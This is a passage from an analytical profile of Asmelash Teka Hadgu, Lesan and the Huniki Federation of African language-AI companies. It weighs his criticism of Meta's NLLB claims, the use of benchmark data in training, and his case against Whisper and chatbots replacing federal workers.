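h_i = max(0, w · x_{i:i+k−1} + b)

where x_{i:i+k−1} contains the numbers for those k characters, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. A common design keeps only each filter's highest value in the sentence, so that the filter becomes a detector for one short sequence of characters, wherever it occurs. This suits dialects, because many of their differences are in sounds and word endings that show up in spelling.

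Random guessing among three equally common dialects would be right a third of the time, so the result is strong. But the original text comes from only a handful of writers. If sentences by the same writer were in both the training and the test data, the network may have learned some of that writer's habits along with the dialect. A test on writers who were not in the training data would be harder.

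The dataset also shows how Lesan gathers material. The release notes acknowledge three authors for the use of their books and list the translators, but they don't record permission from the two Facebook users.

Lesan has since added dialects to its product. The MacArthur Foundation shows a sample of Lesan's translation from English into the dialect of Enderta, the area around Mekelle. Hadgu told the foundation that the company pays people in Tigray for their knowledge of dialects and has gathered colloquial speech that does not exist online. He argued that relying on web scraping would miss "the full range of populations in Tigray". Lesan's 2021 system did use crawled websites, so Lesan differs from larger companies in what it adds to web text.

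Hadgu has also explored what he, Gebru and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, call an "Internet for our Elders". The three wanted to combine speech recognition with translation so that people could use the internet by listening and talking. Much of the knowledge in Tigrayan communities passes from old to young through spoken stories, and a text-based internet is of little use to storytellers who do not read or type. Rebernik described the project in October 2023 as something they were exploring.

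### The Huniki Federation

A company that covers a few languages well has trouble selling to customers who want many. Gebru told the AI Now Institute before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026 that she had heard this from both Lesan and Ghana NLP, an organisation for Ghanaian languages. Potential customers told them to come back with more languages, and some investors advised them to close when a large company announced a model that covered their languages.

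She proposed a federation whose members would stay independent and keep to the languages they know, but share data and offer their systems to customers through a single interface. A business that needed both Twi and Amharic could send all its text there, and the federation would pass each request to the right member's model.

DAIR's *Huniki Federation* shows the logos of six participants: Lesan, Khaya AI, Ghana NLP, Algorine, DAIR and South Africa's Lelapa. Paul Azunre founded both Khaya AI and Ghana NLP, so the group is a little smaller than the list suggests. Azunre was born in Ghana and studied at Swarthmore College and MIT. Khaya offers translation, transcription and text generation in over 30 languages. In *Interview with Dr. Paul Azunre*, he said that Ghana NLP had given Ghanaians their first equivalent of Google Translate and had released Twi datasets that Meta later built on. Hadgu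 has a similar history with HornMT, and the two men have written together about large companies' claims.

The members also plan to share computers. DAIR is building a small data centre so that it and its partners don't have to rent from Amazon or Google. Gebru said that a one-time investment of $400,000 would replace almost $2 million a year in cloud services. On those figures the machines would pay for themselves in under three months of full use, but she did not say whether the $400,000 included electricity and staff. The saving would be smaller if the members used the machines only part of the time.

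According to the MacArthur Foundation, Huniki requires its members to source data ethically. For Lesan, this means paying contributors and treating them as partners. The foundation does not explain the rule in detail, and it reported that the federation was still finalising its membership requirements, so it is unclear what would disqualify an applicant or who would check.

Lesan brings the federation its Amharic and Tigrinya systems and the data and local knowledge behind them. The foundation credits ethical sourcing with making Lesan's product much stronger, and repeats the claim that the product has outperformed Google and Microsoft. The foundation is not impartial, since it has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023, and Lesan's published tests do not isolate the effect of ethical sourcing. The case for paying contributors does not depend on better scores, though. Azunre told the foundation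 that the work is "really about preserving culture", and that he thinks better models follow from this.

On its website, Huniki advertises translation, speech recognition, text-to-speech, custom models and the testing of other companies' systems, and invites businesses to get in touch. DAIR still says it is "incubating" the federation, and describes the single interface and the shared data centre in the future tense. For Gebru, a working example is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for the Māori language and refused to license its data to an American firm. She told Satyanarayana, in *Timnit Gebru* (2026), that DAIR had tried to adopt some of Te Hiku's practices.

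### Present roles

Scientific American's *Stories by Asmelash Teka Hadgu* and his United Nations biography, both undated, list Hadgu as Lesan's chief technology officer and a DAIR fellow. The Cambridge notice of March 2023 and Rebernik's profile of October 2023 list the same two posts. Only DAIR's own profile, also undated, describes the fellowship as part-time. An undated MacArthur Foundation page describes him as a partner in Huniki but gives him no separate title there.

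## His public criticism of large companies' language AI

Since 2023 Hadgu has argued in papers, talks and interviews that large technology companies exaggerate what their language AI can do, especially for African languages. Lesan, where he works, sells translation in competition with products from Google and Microsoft and a free model from Meta, so he knows the subject first-hand but also has a commercial reason to find fault. His papers and articles disclose his position at Lesan.

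His criticism was milder at first. The University of Cambridge notice for his March 2023 seminar describes "remarkable progress" in the field and mentions ChatGPT as one of its products, then discusses hype from companies like Meta about translation. By 2025 he was describing the idea of replacing government staff with such products as catastrophic.

### Exaggerated claims and small developers

Meta announced NLLB in July 2022 as a single model for 200 languages. In his slides for the United Nations, Hadgu quotes Meta's claim that the model "supports 55 African languages with high-quality results".

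In *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023) objected that Meta was giving the impression that it had nearly solved translation for these languages. They described harms to speakers, including the diversion of resources away from local start-ups and the low quality of the companies' datasets and models. They urged African researchers to push back and to support smaller organisations that serve their own communities.

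The diversion of resources is hard to prove. Gebru says investors advised start-ups like Lesan to close after a large company's announcement, which makes it plausible. But her account comes from the side that lost the money, and it doesn't show what the investors would have done without the announcement. Even without Meta, Lesan would have had a problem with customers who wanted more languages than it covers. Funding figures for African language start-ups before and after July 2022, or the investors' own explanations, would be stronger evidence.

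Losing investors to hype is different from losing them to a better product, so the argument depends on whether Meta's claims were false.

Meta's own results help to answer this. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on the model, includes scores on Tico, a set of texts about Covid-19. The scores below use chrF++, which compares short sequences of characters as well as words. It is fairer to Amharic and Tigrinya than BLEU because a word with one wrong ending still gets partial credit.

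| Language | From English | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tagalog | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| Hausa | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Amharic | 36.7 | 60.2 |
| Somali | 31.7 | 36.4 |
| Tigrinya | 30.0 | 56.1 |

It is hard to call the results of this test high-quality. Tigrinya has the lowest score of the 11 languages for translation from English. Part of the gap may come from the Ge'ez script, which uses one character where the Latin alphabet uses two letters, so each mistake lowers the score more. But Somali uses Latin letters and scores almost as badly.

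The model was still an advance. On Flores-200, Meta's own test set, NLLB averaged 60.4 from low-resource languages into English, against 57.1 for Google Translate. Google led by 50.3 to 48.2 from English into those languages. A reader who wanted an English version of an African news story probably gained much more from NLLB than someone who wanted to read the web in Tigrinya.

Meta was also more careful in the paper than in the announcement. In the model card, a summary of a model's uses and limits, it described NLLB-200 as a research model not meant for production, for medical or legal text, or for translating whole documents, which was Lesan's main paid work. An investor who had read the card would have had little reason to think that NLLB made Lesan redundant. This supports Hadgu's complaint about the publicity more than his complaint about the research.

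Before this dispute, Bowman (2021) gave the best reply to campaigns against hype in *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*, arguing that researchers who understate what language technology can do also mislead people and can cause harm. Critics who dismissed NLLB altogether would have made this mistake, given its results when translating into English.

Exaggeration also occurs outside large companies. *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026), a study of research articles on multilingual and low-resource language technology, found unsupported claims about decolonising or rescuing languages in 11% of the articles. It also found that 14%, possibly including some of the same articles, presented technology as the solution to social problems. Lesan overstated how its 2021 results compared with Google's.

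### The dispute over "open" AI

Hadgu made a second argument in his talk to the United Nations Open Science and Open Scholarship Conference. The slides are undated but cite the 2023 paper on hype, so he gave the talk in 2023 or later. The United Nations has held at least four of these conferences, and it is not clear which one he addressed.

He argued that large companies have turned "open" into a marketing term that helps them attract funding and gain market power at the expense of local developers. Citing NLLB as an example, he accused Meta of training on a dataset meant for evaluation, failing to acknowledge or cite HornMT, and using data without a licence, including the JW300 corpus.

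He is right about the training data. An appendix to Meta's paper lists HornMT among the main datasets for training NLLB-200, with five languages and ten language pairs. HornMT has six languages, so Meta left one out, most likely Afar, which NLLB-200 doesn't translate. The title that Meta cited describes HornMT as a "benchmark dataset", so its purpose was clear.

Training NLLB on HornMT harmed other researchers, who can no longer use one of the few shared tests for these languages to compare NLLB fairly with a system like Lesan's. Training on a test set is most harmful when the developer then reports a score on that test, but HornMT is not among the extra benchmarks in the paper's appendix.

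Similarly, Meta lists Tico as training data and also reports scores on it. Meta may have trained on one part and tested on another, which would be normal practice, but the list does not show whether it did. Any overlap between the two would make the scores in the table above too high.

Hadgu's charge about credit is wrong as he stated it. Meta's list cites Hadgu and colleagues beside HornMT, and the bibliography names all three creators and gives the dataset's address. Meta also credits Azunre's English–Twi data. Hadgu may have meant something narrower, since the credit appears about 170 pages into the document and the model card does not name HornMT. Meta's researchers later published the work in Nature as Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2024), *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*. He doesn't specify in his slides which publication he was criticising.

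According to the project's data notes, *No Language Left Behind*, JW300, a collection of translated texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses, was no longer publicly available for training because of licensing issues with the organisation, "though it had already been used for the NLLB project". The passage reads like Meta's own, but it appears here in a third party's modified copy of the code, so it is weaker evidence than the paper. The paper's list doesn't include JW300, but it covers only "some of the main datasets".

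The notes support Hadgu's claims that JW300 was used and that there was a licensing problem. They do not settle the legal question of whether Meta needed a licence it did not have. They are the closest thing to an answer from Meta, though they are not a reply to him. The same question applies to Lesan, which crawled religious websites for its first system.

NLLB's licence gives Hadgu a better argument than the missing citation. It permits only non-commercial use of the model, so a start-up cannot build a product on it. The free software he worked on as a student had no such limit. But the restriction also prevents Lesan's smaller rivals from selling NLLB's translations. Meta also published training code and NLLB-Seed, a set of 6,193 English sentences with professional translations into low-resource languages, under a licence that permits commercial use.

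Hadgu described the result as a vicious cycle in which companies' "open" models become the standard, local developers have to release their data, and the companies then train on it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a system for 1,600 languages, supports the last step. The system's developers roughly rebuilt NLLB's data mix, which may have included HornMT again, and they added parallel text from a partnership programme for underserved languages. There is less evidence that anyone forces local developers to release data. Hadgu and his colleagues published HornMT as an open dataset with a grant, and his slides give no example of compulsion.

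### Curated data against one large model

His alternative is a small system for each language, run by people who speak it. The Huniki Federation is a way of selling such systems together. He told DW in July 2023 that Lesan understands the "limitations and capabilities" of its curated data, whereas Google and Microsoft usually build one gigantic model that is almost impossible to audit. He also wanted the financial rewards to go to the communities that do the work. He told the news site Rest of World, in remarks reported by People of Color in Tech the same month, that Google's and Facebook's translations were low quality compared with those of smaller start-ups. He considered ChatGPT broken or useless for languages with little text online.

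Lesan's 2021 results support part of this, but neither Lesan nor Meta has published a comparison of Lesan's system with NLLB. Teklehaymanot and colleagues' success with extra training on Tigrinya suggests a compromise, because developers can add curated data to large models as well as small ones.

The point about auditing is weaker, because small systems are easier to audit only if their owners open them up. It is a fair criticism of Google and Microsoft, which keep their models closed, although Hadgu has audited both from outside by testing their translations. But researchers can download NLLB and read a list of its main training data, so anyone can check his charge about HornMT. Lesan's 2021 paper does not give the size of its training corpus.

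### From Whisper to federal workers

Hadgu's broadest case against general-purpose AI is *Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare*, which he wrote with Gebru for Scientific American in July 2025. They were responding to plans by the Trump administration and its Department of Government Efficiency to replace, in one official's words, "the human workforce with machines". Their main evidence was that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke.

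Their explanation is that Whisper, like the decoder in Lesan's translator, chooses each token (a word or part of a word) using both its input, here a recording, and the text so far. When speech is clear, the choice depends mostly on the sound. During a long pause, the sound provides almost no information, and the model can continue with whatever usually follows such text. In one case, the transcript of a recording of "Cinderella danced with the prince and…" ended with "Thank you for watching!"

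Hadgu and Gebru also blamed the vast, noisy training data, in which audio is not precisely matched to text. Older systems misspelled words or mistranscribed phrases, but fluent, invented text is more dangerous because the reader gets no hint that anything is wrong.

The article doesn't mention how often this happens. For the study behind it, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The speakers were 437 Americans with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for text that changed between the two runs, then checked it by hand. They found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the 312 affected transcripts, 38% (roughly one in 220 of all transcripts) contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address.

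The true rate could be higher, because the method misses an invention that comes out the same way twice. It could also be lower, because about 40% of the recordings came from people with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer, and Koenecke and colleagues found that inventions were more common in recordings with longer pauses. That finding fits the mechanism that Hadgu and Gebru proposed.

A rate of about 1% is still serious for medical or court records. The recordings averaged ten seconds, so an hour of similar speech would contain about four invented passages. But that rate does not justify the article's description of systems that can't do basic transcription "without making up large swaths of text". Koenecke and colleagues found many transcripts highly accurate and reported that Whisper outperformed its commercial competitors as of 2023. Other widely used tools did better at avoiding inventions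 during pauses, however, according to a news text in the AI Incident Database.

Later research confirms the defect but complicates the explanation. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a newer version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings with no speech in them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues report a figure of 86.88% from another test in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). These rates depend on which sounds are used and can't be compared with the 1.4% for ordinary speech.

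Aparin and colleagues also found that Whisper's internal signals can be used to predict when it will invent text. By adjusting those signals, they cut the rate of invented text to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. The defect can therefore be partly repaired without a new architecture, though a rate of 27% is still high.

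Whisper is also an odd example of "one model for everything", since it only processes speech. Systems that specialise in speech recognition have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them produced text for 25% to 29% of recordings of noise, compared with 4.5% for a model trained to recognise uncertainty. The result supports Hadgu's recommendation of careful training for a task, but specialising was not enough by itself. Lesan's translator could in principle invent fluent text too, since it generates words in the same way.

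Hadgu and Gebru used Whisper's failures to argue that if AI fails at a task as well defined as transcription, it will do worse at the open-ended work of a government office. The inference is weak because how easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for a machine, and a speech model's behaviour during silence is little evidence of how well a chatbot summarises a report or writes code. They needed error rates for chatbots on office tasks, which the article does not give.

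They went further, claiming that "a tool that supposedly does everything won't be able to do anything well". As of late 2026 this is false, because general-purpose language models do expert-level work in programming and mathematics. The claim was too strong even for Whisper. The 2026 paper *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes it as transcribing speech "extremely well".

Their conclusion about federal workers does not depend on that claim, however. Programmers can test code and mathematicians can check a proof, but a person whose benefits a chatbot wrongly cancels may not find out until the money fails to arrive. A low error rate can still harm many people when an agency serves millions, and mistakes in fluent text are hard for the remaining staff to catch. These are good reasons to keep people responsible for such decisions, but not to deny them AI tools.

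Hadgu and Gebru used the word "catastrophic" only for the prospect of replacing these workers. Hadgu does not discuss the risk that advanced AI could escape human control or threaten humanity in the article, his United Nations slides or his interviews with DW and Rest of World. Gebru has written and spoken about that debate separately, but her views on it are not evidence of his.
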